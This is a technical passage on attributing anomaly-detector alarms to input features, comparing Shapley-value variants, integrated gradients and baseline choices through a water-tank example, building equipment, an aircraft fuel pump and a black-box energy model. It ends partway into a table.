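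Even with the penalty, every subset of features poses its own minimisation problem. The shortcut is to solve only $n + 1$ problems for $n$ features: one with every feature free, and one for each feature held fixed alone. Call the solutions $\hat{x}(\varnothing)$ and $\hat{x}(\{i\})$. For every subset, including those with a single known feature, the algorithm then fills each missing feature $j$ with an average of these solutions:

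$$\tilde{x}_j(A) = \frac{1}{|A| + 1}\Big(\hat{x}_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in A} \hat{x}_j(\{i\})\Big)$$

With 20 features, the algorithm then runs 21 searches instead of over a million. For $n$ features, it draws $2n + 2048$ random subsets, scores the filled-in observation for each, and fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which features are present. The model's coefficients are the attributions. Takeishi and Kawahara consider this fast enough for 100 to 500 features.

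The shortcut makes the attributions less accurate, as the tank example shows. With sensor 1 fixed at 3, the best value for sensor 2 is 2.7, but the shortcut averages this with the 0 from the unconstrained problem and uses 1.35. The score for sensor 1 alone becomes 18.6 instead of 9, and the attributions become (33.0, 14.4) instead of (28.2, 19.2), which brings them closer to those from the mean baseline. Approximations like this can also bring back negative attributions. Takeishi and Kawahara saw a few and got better results by treating only features with positive attributions as suspects.

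### Tests with planted anomalies

Takeishi had earlier tested conditional averaging on the reconstruction error of PCA. He first considered retraining PCA on every subset of features, but that would require storing many models or the training data and choosing the number of components for each subset. Conditional averaging needs only the full model. A probabilistic version of PCA treats the data as Gaussian, so there are exact formulas for the distribution of the missing features given the known ones and for the average error over that distribution.

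The data were the car specifications mentioned earlier, which cover 11 features of models sold in 2004. Takeishi fitted PCA with eight components to 300 cars and kept 87 for testing. In each trial he replaced one value of one test car with the largest value of that feature among the test cars, which made 957 trials. He then repeated the trials with the smallest values. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the altered feature ranked first or in the top three.

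| | Largest value: first | Largest value: top three | Smallest value: first | Smallest value: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reconstruction errors | 31.6 | 60.5 | 27.1 | 47.1 |
| Shapley values | 48.4 | 80.1 | 48.4 | 71.0 |

Random guessing would succeed 9% and 27% of the time. The Shapley values do clearly better but still put the wrong feature first in more than half of the trials. Some of these errors come from the experiment's design. Each feature's largest value already belonged to at least one test car, so the replacement changed nothing in at least 11 trials, and a small change, such as making a heavy car slightly heavier, barely creates an anomaly.

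Takeishi also tested ten public anomaly datasets, but the causes of the anomalies were unknown, so he could only compare the Shapley values with the raw reconstruction errors. Their correlation was above 0.9 on four datasets but fell to 0.66 for the anomalies in a dataset of wines. Raw errors are therefore often a fair substitute for Shapley values, but a user cannot tell in advance when they will be. Shapley values don't help in the tank example either. For (3, 0), conditional averaging assigns 2.22 points of the PCA error to sensor 1 and 2.18 to sensor 2, compared with raw errors of 2.25 each.

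The 2020 paper by Takeishi and Kawahara covers a wider range of detectors. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which scores by negative log-likelihood; a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder with randomised codes; and DAGMM, which fits a Gaussian mixture to an autoencoder's codes and errors. The variational autoencoder gives two scores, its reconstruction error and a bound on the negative log-likelihood. The six datasets have between 6 and 274 features and include thyroid tests, breast tumour samples, network intrusions and heart recordings.

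For each combination, Takeishi and Kawahara altered one feature of a normal observation by one to two standard deviations, or flipped it if it was binary, and repeated this 100 times. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the altered feature, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. IG used the training mean as its baseline. Kernel SHAP used eight cluster centres from the training data, and a variant used the observation's eight nearest neighbours there. Averaged over the six datasets, the results were:

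| Anomaly score | Each feature scored alone | IG | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP, nearest neighbours | Minimising rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder, likelihood bound | – | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| DAGMM | – | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The minimising rule beat ordinary kernel SHAP in 22 of the 24 combinations. Against IG, it won 16, tied 5 and lost 3. IG came close to the minimising rule on the autoencoder but failed on DAGMM. On DAGMM with the six thyroid features, IG's reciprocal rank was 0.22, whereas a random order would average 0.41, so IG tended to rank the altered feature near the bottom.

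Two comparisons in the table make the new rule's advantage look smaller. For the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the feature-by-feature errors did just as well without any Shapley calculation. Takeishi and Kawahara suggest that such simple scores benefited because features were altered independently of the others. The nearest-neighbour variant has poor averages because of one dataset of binary features, where it scored 0.09 with every detector. On the other five datasets it averaged 0.70, against 0.69 for the minimising rule. Much of the improvement over kernel SHAP may therefore come from using a baseline close to the observation, however it is found. The minimising rule does have the practical advantage of not needing the training data after the detector is built.

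Results on real anomalies were less consistent. The features at fault were unknown, so Takeishi and Kawahara used the feature that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups as a proxy. With the Gaussian mixture, the minimising rule scored 0.97 on the thyroid data, against 0.62 for IG and 0.79 for kernel SHAP. On the intrusion data IG did better, with 0.90 against 0.75, and on the breast tumour data all three scored 0.28. The feature that differs most between the groups may not be what is wrong with each anomaly, so low agreement with it is weak evidence against a method.

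Tritscher and colleagues later tested SHAP with different replacement values on 86 cases of simulated accounting fraud in which auditors had marked the suspicious fields. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that an attribution ranks a marked field above an unmarked one. It was 56% with nearest neighbours, 74% with the training mean, 82% with zeros and 89% with the minimising rule. The poor result for nearest neighbours shows that taking values from a realistic source is not enough, because combining parts of an anomalous record and a normal one can create a new anomaly.

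On photographs of defective wire mesh, the minimising rule fell to 58%, below all the simpler fillings. The search had lowered the detector's score with changes too small to see, while the bent wire remained in the picture. Such changes exploit errors in the detector, so a low score no longer means that the filled-in image is normal. Tritscher and colleagues suggest restricting the search to plausible inputs.

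### Explaining an autoencoder one feature at a time

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains the reconstruction errors of individual features rather than the total score. The method selects the features with the largest errors, typically enough to cover 80% of the total. For each one, it runs kernel SHAP on the reconstructed value to find which other inputs influenced it. Inputs that pushed the reconstructed value away from the true one count as contributing to the anomaly, and those that pushed it closer count as offsetting it.

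Their example is a large painkiller prescription for a healthy 30-year-old. On a scale from 0 to 1, the amount is 1, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. His age, his clean medical history and a prescription five days earlier contribute to the error because they led the network to predict a small amount. A recent car accident offsets the error. An investigator learns from this why the amount looked odd and what might excuse it, which one number per feature could not convey.

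In the tank, where PCA rebuilds (3, 0) as (1.5, 1.5), the method would attribute sensor 2's overly high rebuilt value to sensor 1's reading of 3. That is correct whichever thermometer has failed. But the method explains the rebuilt value and uses the error only to determine which sign counts as contributing. Idé and Abe's objection to explaining a prediction instead of its deviation therefore partly applies, although an autoencoder does receive the measured value as an input.

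Antwarg and colleagues also tried kernel SHAP on the total error. It mostly gave the highest attributions to the features that already had the highest reconstruction errors, which is one reason they preferred the more detailed version.

They tested the method with a car manufacturer that wanted to find fraud and mistakes in 15,000 warranty claims, each with 1,000 features. The manufacturer's experts reviewed the 114 most anomalous claims with the explanations beside them. In over 85% of those claims, the first one to three explanatory features accounted for the anomaly. Four experts said in interviews that the display helped them decide where to look. No group worked without the explanations, so the study cannot show that they led to faster or better decisions.

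Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which two of six features were sums of others, for instance $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$. They changed one sum in each of 5,000 records and counted an explanation as correct if it named all the features in the broken relation, such as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$. Only seven explanations failed, and these succeeded with a larger background set. This confirms that the method finds the broken relation, but the test was easy because explanations didn't have to identify which feature in the relation had changed.

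They then edited real anomalies to see whether changing the features an explanation had identified lowered the score. For credit card payments, the average error fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with the features SHAP selected and to about 0.0181 with random ones, so most of the reduction did not depend on the explanation. With the features LIME selected, the error fell less than with random ones, to about 0.0188. For network intrusions, setting the feature with the largest error to its mean more than doubled the score, from 0.0005 to 0.0011, which can happen because a mean value can be abnormal given the values of the other features.

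### The dispute over correlated features

Kernel SHAP draws the missing features from the background data independently of the known ones. The paper that introduced SHAP defined $v(A)$ as a conditional average and treated independent replacement as a convenient approximation. Several groups then built more accurate approximations of the conditional average, which raised the question of whether these improved the attributions.

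Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Shapley values should replace missing features independently of the known ones, rather than average over them conditionally. A model's inputs cause its output, so to learn what one input does, one should set it and leave the others unchanged, even if the features are related in the outside world. In their example, a function returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two are always equal in the data. Conditional averaging gives $x_2$ half of the credit because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, while independent replacement gives it none.

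Conditional averaging can also attribute part of an alarm to a sensor that the detector never reads. Suppose the log contains readings from two sensors, but the detector reads only sensor 1 and uses $x_1^2$ as its score. At (3, 2.7) the score is 9, and its normal average is 1, which leaves 8 points to divide. Conditional averaging gives 5.5 points to sensor 1 and 2.5 to sensor 2.

Janzing and colleagues support their case with experiments on simulated and real data, in which independent replacement comes much closer to the attributions they treat as correct. They define a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient in a linear model times its distance from its mean. Independent replacement gives this answer by definition, so the experiments measure how far the two rules diverge but cannot show which is right.

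Critics of independent replacement object that it creates impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing any one of the three independently almost always breaks this relationship, producing data unlike any the model was trained on. The paper also cites work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations looked fair.

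An anomaly detector gives impossible inputs high scores because it is built to detect them, whereas most models just give unreliable outputs. In the tank, keeping sensor 1 at 3 and drawing sensor 2 independently from its normal readings gives an average score of 52.6, higher than the alarm's 47.4. The resulting attributions are 46.4 for sensor 1 and −1.0 for sensor 2, almost the same as with the mean as baseline.

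Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", since conditional averaging has its own difficulties. It requires a model of how every subset of features predicts the rest, and its results depend on which columns are counted as features. Suppose the tank's log stores sensor 2's reading twice, and the detector uses one copy. The detector and the water are unchanged, but for (3, 0), sensor 1's attribution rises from 27.2 to 33.6, and the two copies get 5.9 each, together well below sensor 2's earlier 18.2.

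### Which rule suits which question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and lowered each applicant's predicted risk by setting the highest-ranked features to their means, one after another. The ranking from independent replacement reduced the risk far more, since an applicant gains nothing from changing a feature the bank's model ignores. Like the test by Janzing and colleagues, this one favors independent replacement because it changes features without adjusting the correlated ones.

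In their other example, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a model that keeps few genes from any correlated group. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 than independent replacement did, because it gave credit to genes the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment, who uses the model only to learn about the patients. Independent replacement also did better with a kind of model that spreads weight over correlated genes.

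The same distinction applies to alarms. An engineer who wants to know why the detector fired, perhaps because it raises too many alarms, needs independent replacement or a baseline, since attributing the alarm to a column the detector does not use would lead her to the wrong part of the model. Conditional averaging is better for a technician looking for readings that disagree with the rest of the plant, because his question is about the data. Attributing the alarm to a sensor the detector does not use may even help him if that sensor shows the same disturbance.

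Conditional averaging is harder to justify for anomalies than for genes, however, because it predicts the missing readings from the known ones, and in an alarm some of the known ones may be false. If sensor 1 has drifted, the 2.7 predicted for sensor 2 is based on a faulty reading. Takeishi and Kawahara add that a distribution learned from normal data provides little basis for prediction when the known readings are unlike any in that data, so they consider approximating the conditional distribution unrealistic.

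The minimising rule avoids part of the dispute. With no limit on distance, a feature the detector ignores gets an attribution of exactly zero, because fixing it cannot change the lowest score. The values the rule fills in also respect correlations, as long as the detector has learned them. The rule is true to the model without testing it on unrealistic inputs, but the wire mesh photographs show that this depends on the detector giving low scores only to normal inputs.

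Knowing why features are correlated can help too. In the linear examples of *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), attributions based on cause and effect match independent replacement when two features share a common cause, and match conditional averaging when each influences the other. The water affects both thermometers, and forcing one to read 3 would not change the other. This favours independent replacement for describing the effect of changing one reading, even though conditional averaging better describes how the readings disagree.

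Later work uses both versions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends independent replacement for models that use few features and conditional averaging for highly correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and runs its fairness test with both versions.

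Running both independent replacement and conditional averaging takes little compute for a detector as simple as the tank's, and the difference between their results is informative. Sensor 2 gets −1.0 from independent replacement and 18.2 from conditional averaging. Its reading of 0 is unremarkable alone but far from the value predicted from sensor 1, so the technician has reason to compare the two thermometers before replacing either.

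## Integrated gradients for faulty building and aircraft equipment

A technician who looks after thousands of devices cannot compare two attribution methods on every alarm, so someone has to choose one method and a baseline rule in advance. Google's engineers did this for a pilot system that, according to Sipple, monitors over 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings in California's Bay Area. The devices include boilers, chillers, power meters and variable air volume (VAV) units, which control the flow and temperature of the air entering a room.

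### From an alarm to the nearest normal reading

Each device sends between 4 and 20 measurements every five to ten minutes. The engineers had no comprehensive record of faults to train on, and rule-based detectors raised too many false alarms. They therefore used the classifier described earlier, which learns to tell real readings from randomly generated ones. The software groups similar devices into cohorts, trains one classifier per cohort, and periodically retrains it on recent data to account for seasonal changes.

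Sipple tested the detector on two weeks of readings from 15 VAV units. A neural-network version gave a faulty reading a higher anomaly score than a normal one 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the best of four other detectors. A version built from decision trees reached 95%. But a tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients (IG) does not work on it. The pilot system uses the neural network.

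When a reading $x$ sets off an alarm, the software takes the baseline from the training data. It first keeps the observations that the classifier is almost certain are normal, meaning that its output $F(u)$ is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Sipple set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 in his demonstration. From this set, $U^*$, the software picks the observation closest to the alarm:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U^*} \lVert x - u \rVert$$

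Distances are only meaningful if all features share a scale, so the software normalises the features first. IG then follows the straight line from $u^*$ to $x$. The anomaly score is near 0 at $u^*$ and near 1 at $x$, so the attributions add up to about 1 and the technician can read each one as a feature's percentage contribution to the anomaly score.

Sipple chose the nearest point because devices have operating modes. During working hours, a VAV unit runs in comfort mode, with its heating and cooling setpoints close together. At other times it runs in an eco mode that allows a wider temperature range. If a unit failed at night, using a daytime baseline could attribute part of the anomaly to the setpoints, even though they had changed on schedule.

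Sipple shows attributions only for artificial data with 16 features, where three abnormal features were assigned most of the blame for an anomaly. For the real buildings, he reports that facilities managers decided in a daily review to call technician support for over 44% of device-level anomalies, for problems such as stuck dampers and failing sensors. Most of the alarms that needed no action came from exceptional areas such as laboratories. The 44% measures how often the detector found something worth a visit. It is weak evidence of whether the attributions helped, because Sipple does not compare it with the rate for a team or a period without attributions.

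### A baseline for every operating mode

The search for the nearest point takes time proportional to the size of $U^*$, so a smaller set is faster to search. But a device may spend most of its time in one mode, and a random sample may then contain few or no points from the others. Sipple and Youssef therefore group the confidently normal points into clusters and pick up to a fixed number at random from each. They recommend DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying in the same dense region, because it determines the number of clusters itself and can find clusters with irregular shapes. In plots of three measurements from 36 VAV units, the clustered sample covered the normal region better than a random sample more than twice its size.

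Sipple and Youssef support the nearest-point rule with findings from psychology. People judge similarity by something like distance, and they understand an event better when they can compare it with one that did not happen. The nearest normal point is also the simplest comparison, since it requires the least change.

The attribution may still not be unique. In the paper's illustration, an anomaly is equally far from two modes. One baseline attributes the anomaly entirely to the first feature and the other entirely to the second, and Sipple and Youssef accept both as valid. The thermostat with a reading of 17 °C and a setpoint of 21 °C is such a case, because an ordinary morning and an ordinary night are both exactly 4 degrees away. Sipple's building data include the hour and the day of the week, which would break the tie because a reading from ten in the morning is then closer to other mornings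 than to any night.

Within a single mode, the exact choice of baseline should matter less, and Sipple and Youssef offer a theorem to this effect. It takes two baselines $c_1$ and $c_2$ that are equally far from the anomaly $a$ and have the same score. As the baselines approach each other, the difference between their attributions is supposed to vanish for every feature $d$:

$$\lim_{\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert \to 0} \big(\mathrm{IG}_d(a, c_1) - \mathrm{IG}_d(a, c_2)\big) = 0$$

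The proof also assumes that the gradient is bounded, but these conditions are not sufficient. Suppose the anomaly score is the larger of two features, $s(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and the anomaly is (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0.01), the second feature is larger along the whole line, so it gets the entire attribution of 0.99. From (0.01, 0), the first feature gets all of it. Both baselines meet every condition, and moving them closer together still leaves the entire attribution on one feature or the other. The proof's mistake is to replace the line to one baseline with the line to the other plus the short gap between them. That step is valid for the change in the total score, but a single feature's share depends on the path, as it did in the water tank.

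The counterexample requires a score with a crease, where the gradient jumps, and a line that runs right beside the crease. Networks like Sipple's can have such creases because their hidden units switch on abruptly. If the gradient changes continuously, the theorem's conclusion holds even without equal distances or equal scores.

Even so, it only covers baselines that are very close together. In the tank, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.3) changes the attributions from (47.4, 0) to (43.1, 4.2). Two normal readings from the same mode can easily be further apart than these two baselines.

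### Zero, the mean, the nearest point or many points

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, recommended a baseline that scores near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal". If the baseline scores zero, the attributions add up to the observation's score. The baseline should also lack signal because a carefully doctored photograph can score zero too, and using it as the baseline would make the attributions partly reflect the doctoring.

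For an anomaly detector, the advice about near-zero scores still works if engineers apply it to the anomaly score. They have to reverse it for Sipple's classifier output, which is near 1 for normal observations. The advice about absent signals does not apply, because a row of zero readings is abnormal.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that a zero baseline would give no attribution to a blood sugar level of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

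*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the near-zero rule. Its example is a network that outputs the coordinates of a box around an object, where a black image does not give a near-zero output. It proposes choosing the baseline from the input alone. This is reasonable for coordinates, where zero has no special meaning, but a low anomaly score indicates that the input is normal. Ignoring the score would permit baselines that are more abnormal than the input that raised the alarm.

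The tank example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the water averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so the reading (3, 0) means 23 °C and 20 °C. The table compares five baseline rules on this reading, whose squared Mahalanobis distance is 47.4.

| Rule | Baseline (°C) | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both thermometers | 0, 0 | 121.1 | −494.7 |
| Mean | 20, 20 | 47.4 | 0 |
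| Nearest reading at the alarm cutoff of 7.4 | 21.9, 20.8 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| Nearest reading with a score of 1 or less | 21.0, 20.8 | 35.0 | 11.3 |
| Average over all normal readings | – | 46.4 | −1.0 |

With a baseline of zero, IG compares the alarm with freezing water, which scores 421 in this tank. The attributions therefore explain why the alarm is 374 points less abnormal than freezing water, which doesn't help explain why the alarm was raised.

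The mean is a sensible baseline here because the tank has only one mode. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which deals with models of weather-like systems, warns that a mean state may be a problematic baseline if the system never visits it, which is common when there are many variables. Sipple's artificial data, for example, have two modes, centred at +2.4 and −2.4 in each of 16 features, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The overall mean is therefore 3.4 standard deviations from both modes in every feature, and any competent detector would flag it. The geoscience paper's alternatives include an average that varies with the day of the year, which is similar to taking the baseline from the current operating mode.

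The two nearest-point rows differ in how normal the baseline has to be. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends the closest point on a classifier's decision boundary. For a detector, this point shows the smallest change that would stop the alarm, but its values are barely acceptable, so they make poor expected readings. Sipple's confidently normal points are more like the row with a score of 1 or less. Sensor 1 gets 61% of the blame with the boundary baseline, 76% with that row's baseline and 100% with the mean. The attribution therefore depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and anyone who reports such an attribution should also report $\varepsilon$.

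As noted earlier, averaging over all normal readings gives readings from irrelevant modes as much weight as those from relevant ones. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compromises by giving SHAP a background of normal samples that resemble each anomaly.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, suspect that no fixed baseline can both suit every input and stay close to the data. Black images and random noise are both outliers to an image classifier, so explanations relative to them may be irrelevant. *FRInGe* defines the reference in terms of the model's predictions instead of choosing a reference input. For a detector, this would not determine which mode the reference should represent, since normal readings from every mode have the same low score.

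Experiments have not settled which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several but did not name a best one. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 images and measured how fast an image classifier lost confidence. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred baseline did well when they also used blurring to remove the pixels, which suggests that the results depend partly on how closely the baseline matches the removal method.

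For equipment with distinct operating modes, the nearest reading that the detector confidently classifies as normal looks like the best default baseline, mainly because it gives the technician expected values that the device could have produced. This baseline will mislead the technician if the fault has pushed the device towards another mode.

### One faulty sensor and one faulty fuel pump

Sipple and Youssef compared IG with SHAP and LIME on two real faults. In a VAV unit, a temperature sensor failed intermittently and produced 406 anomalous observations of 12 features. Airflow was well above its setpoint and the hot-water valve stayed fully open, but the room temperature was still below its setpoint. In a small aircraft, the fuel pump partially failed in flight and produced 448 anomalous observations of 16 features. Fuel pressure, normally 50 to 80 psi, reached 80 to 120 psi during the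 failure. Both detectors separated normal from anomalous observations well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.99 and 0.94.

The VAV unit is an exception to Sipple's rule of thumb that an anomaly attributed to a single feature usually means a broken sensor. Its sensor was broken, but several features were abnormal, presumably because the unit's controller acts on the sensor's readings.

Technicians marked the features that matter for diagnosing each fault. If they marked $k$ features, each of these has a target blame $\beta_i$ of $1/k$ and every other feature has a target of zero. The blame-attribution error is the average gap between the attribution $b_i$ and the target over all $n$ features:

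$$E(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert b_i - \beta_i \rvert$$

The table gives the average errors in per cent. The last two columns follow from the formula and are not among the paper's results.

| | IG | SHAP | LIME | Blank explanation | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAV unit, 12 features | 7.5 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Aircraft, 16 features | 6.0 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

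IG had the lowest error on both faults, and the differences were statistically significant. But the errors look small only because the formula divides by the number of features. If an attribution adds up to 1, as IG's does for a clear-cut alarm, any attribution missing from one feature must have gone to another, so the misplaced share is half the sum of the absolute errors. By this measure, IG misplaced 45% of the attribution on the VAV unit and 48% on the aircraft.

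The paper's definition allows a blank explanation, which gives every feature zero blame, because the blame only has to add up to 1 or less. A blank explanation would score nearly as well as IG on both faults and better than SHAP and LIME.

An attribution can have a high error even if it blames only relevant features. Suppose technicians marked three of the VAV unit's 12 features, and an attribution put all the blame on one of them. A technician might be happy with it, but its error would be 11.1%, worse than that of the blank explanation. Sipple and Youssef weighted the marked features equally because their technicians found it impractical to say which mattered more. They do not report how many features the technicians marked, so we cannot tell how much of IG's error comes from dividing blame unevenly among the right features. The ranking measures in the tests by Takeishi and Kawahara and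 by Tritscher and colleagues avoid this problem.

LIME's average error on the aircraft was 12.8%, which is too high for attributions that meet the paper's constraints. Each feature's blame must be between 0 and 1, and the total must be at most 1. The worst possible attribution then puts all the blame on unmarked features, for a summed gap of 2 and an average of 12.5%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so at least some of LIME's attributions must have included negative numbers or added up to more than 1. LIME's coefficients can do both, and the paper does not describe how it rescaled them, or SHAP's values, before the comparison. Part of the difference in error between the methods may therefore reflect the size of their numbers rather than which features received the blame.

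Another weakness of the comparison with SHAP is that the paper does not specify SHAP's background data. IG used a nearby normal point for each alarm. Using nearest neighbours as background data improved kernel SHAP's average results in Takeishi and Kawahara's tests, so SHAP's disadvantage here may come largely from its background data. A fair test would compute Shapley values from the same point $u^*$. The two methods would then agree exactly for a squared Mahalanobis distance, and any remaining difference for the neural network would come from the methods themselves.

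The sample sizes also make the evidence look stronger than it is. All 406 VAV observations come from one failing sensor, and all 448 aircraft observations come from one failing pump. Successive readings of the same fault resemble each other, but the significance test treats them as independent. The result suggests that IG did better on these two faults by this measure, but gives little reason to expect the same on other faults.

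Another test in the same paper covers more faults. Technicians recorded which component they had replaced or reconfigured in 53 repairs of VAV units, and Sipple and Youssef counted an attribution as successful if it identified at least one feature associated with that component. For a failed damper, for example, it had to identify the airflow or its setpoint. The attributions succeeded in 51 cases, or 96%. The criterion is lenient, and without a figure for SHAP, LIME or random guessing, it is hard to tell how much of the 96% is due to IG. This test is still the better evidence of the two, because its labels come from actual repairs on many devices.

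Both failures involved devices that technicians repaired long after the fault began. A heating failure that Sipple and Youssef followed through one day suggests why the delay matters. At 11:40 the hot water supplied to a VAV unit turned cool. By 11:54 the heating valve had opened fully, against an expected 50%, and IG assigned it 74% of the blame. By 12:24 the unit had also raised its airflow to compensate, and IG split most of the blame between the valve (43%) and the airflow (41%). Sipple and Youssef advise technicians to look at the earliest anomalous observations. In this case, even those led IG to blame the valve, which was responding correctly to water that was too cold.

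### Axioms and impossibility theorems

Sipple and Youssef also defend IG on theoretical grounds. They want an attribution method to be complete and contrastive, meaning that it compares the anomaly with a normal point. A feature should get blame if and only if changing it changes the score, and the blame should be in proportion to its influence on the score. They conclude that IG meets all these requirements, while LIME and most implementations of SHAP fail because they are not contrastive.

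The argument is weaker than it looks. The paper defines a feature's influence along a path as its integrated gradient, so the theorem that IG is proportional is true by definition. SHAP lacks a contrast only in the way people usually run it, and the paper cites work that gives SHAP baselines of this kind.

Completeness, which sounds harmless, is the target of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who wants to infer from an attribution how the model responds when one feature changes by up to some amount $\delta$ around its observed value. The user may want to know whether raising the feature would raise the output, for instance, or whether the output depends on it at all. Any rule for drawing such a conclusion has a specificity and a sensitivity, the rates at which it is right when the model does not have the behaviour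 in question and when it does. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both for the worst model in the class and prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP have both properties. A coin toss already reaches the limit in the inequality, so no rule based on these attributions comes with a guarantee of doing better.

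An integrated gradients attribution doesn't show whether a slightly lower reading would reduce the anomaly score. Suppose a detector has a single feature, and its score is 0 at the baseline reading of 0 and 10 at the observed reading of 3. By completeness, the attribution is 10, the difference between the two scores, whether the score is still rising at 3 or peaked at 2.5 and is falling. Lowering the reading slightly would reduce the score in the first case and increase it in the second.

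The theorem assumes that some of the baseline's weight lies outside the range of $\pm\delta$ around the observed value, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough. Linear models are not, and for them the attributions do reveal how the output responds.

These assumptions still apply to a nearest-normal baseline. It lies outside the range for exactly those features that have to move furthest, which are likely to receive large attributions. Technically, the theorem does not cover Sipple's detector, because its score is limited to between 0 and 1, but the network's output before the final squashing step is unbounded.

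A stronger reply is that a worst case may include networks that training on real data would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, as one might expect for questions about small changes. However, none of these networks was an anomaly detector, and the IG baselines were each feature's mean and minimum.

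The technician also has a different question, which is what readings separate the faulty device from a normal one. Answering it requires a comparison over the whole distance to the baseline, so completeness is a reasonable requirement. The theorems undermine two inferences from IG's numbers, that the detector ignores a sensor with no blame and that the reading of a sensor with positive blame should come down a little. The first inference already failed for sensor 2 in the tank. The theorems do not imply that IG is no better than guessing at finding a stuck damper.

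To find out how the detector responds, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input many times and scoring each altered version. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a small change matters, without false positives, if the model's output cannot change too steeply.

A version of this is feasible for equipment with few sensors. With 12 features, there are 4,096 ways to combine a VAV unit's observed readings with the expected ones from $u^*$, only about twice the 2,000 gradient steps that Sipple used for a single explanation. Scoring all of them would reveal the smallest set of readings whose correction clears the alarm, although some combinations might themselves be abnormal. The aircraft's 16 features give 65,536 combinations, which is still manageable for a small network, and the 20 features of the largest devices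 in Google's system give more than a million.

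## Unexpected building energy use

Google's engineers trained their own detector and kept its data, but facilities managers who buy software often have neither the model nor its training data. In Idé and Abe's case, a commercial tool predicts an office building's electricity use from the weather, the time of day and the day of the week, and on some days the metered use is quite different. The managers can send the tool any inputs and see its predictions, but they cannot look inside it and do not have its training data. Idé and Abe call such a model "doubly black-box".

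Let $x$ be the inputs, $f(x)$ the prediction and $y$ the measurement. The anomaly score is again the negative log-likelihood of the measurement. If prediction errors are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the score is

$$s(x, y) = \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The managers want to know which inputs account for the gap between $f(x)$ and $y$. Idé and Abe prove that applying integrated gradients (IG), Shapley values or LIME to the difference $f(x) - y$ gives the same attributions whatever the meter showed.

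### How the measurement drops out

The proof is short for each method. In IG, the measurement is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Expected IG has the same problem because averaging over many baselines leaves the gradient at zero.

A Shapley value compares the output with and without a feature. Both outputs contain the same $-y$, which cancels in the subtraction.

In LIME, changing the measurement $y$ shifts $f(x) - y$ by the same amount at every nearby point. This changes the linear model's intercept but not its slopes.

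Suppose the model is $f = 2a + b$ and an observation has $a = b = 1$, so the prediction is 3. With a baseline of zero, IG attributes 2 to $a$ and 1 to $b$ whether the meter shows 5, 1 or 3, even though a reading of 3 matches the prediction and leaves no anomaly to explain.

The missing information would appear if the measurement were also treated as a feature. Suppose its baseline value is 0, the model's prediction at the baseline input. The measurement's attribution is then −5 in the first case and −1 in the second, and the three attributions add up to the deviations of −2 and 2. Idé and Abe divide the deviation among the inputs only, so they leave out the only attribution that depends on the meter.

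### Squaring the deviation

The proofs require the measurement to enter linearly, so they do not cover the squared deviation in the anomaly score. The table shows the attributions for $a$ and $b$ in the same example.

| Meter reading | IG of $f - y$ | IG of $(f - y)^2$ | LIME on $(f - y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
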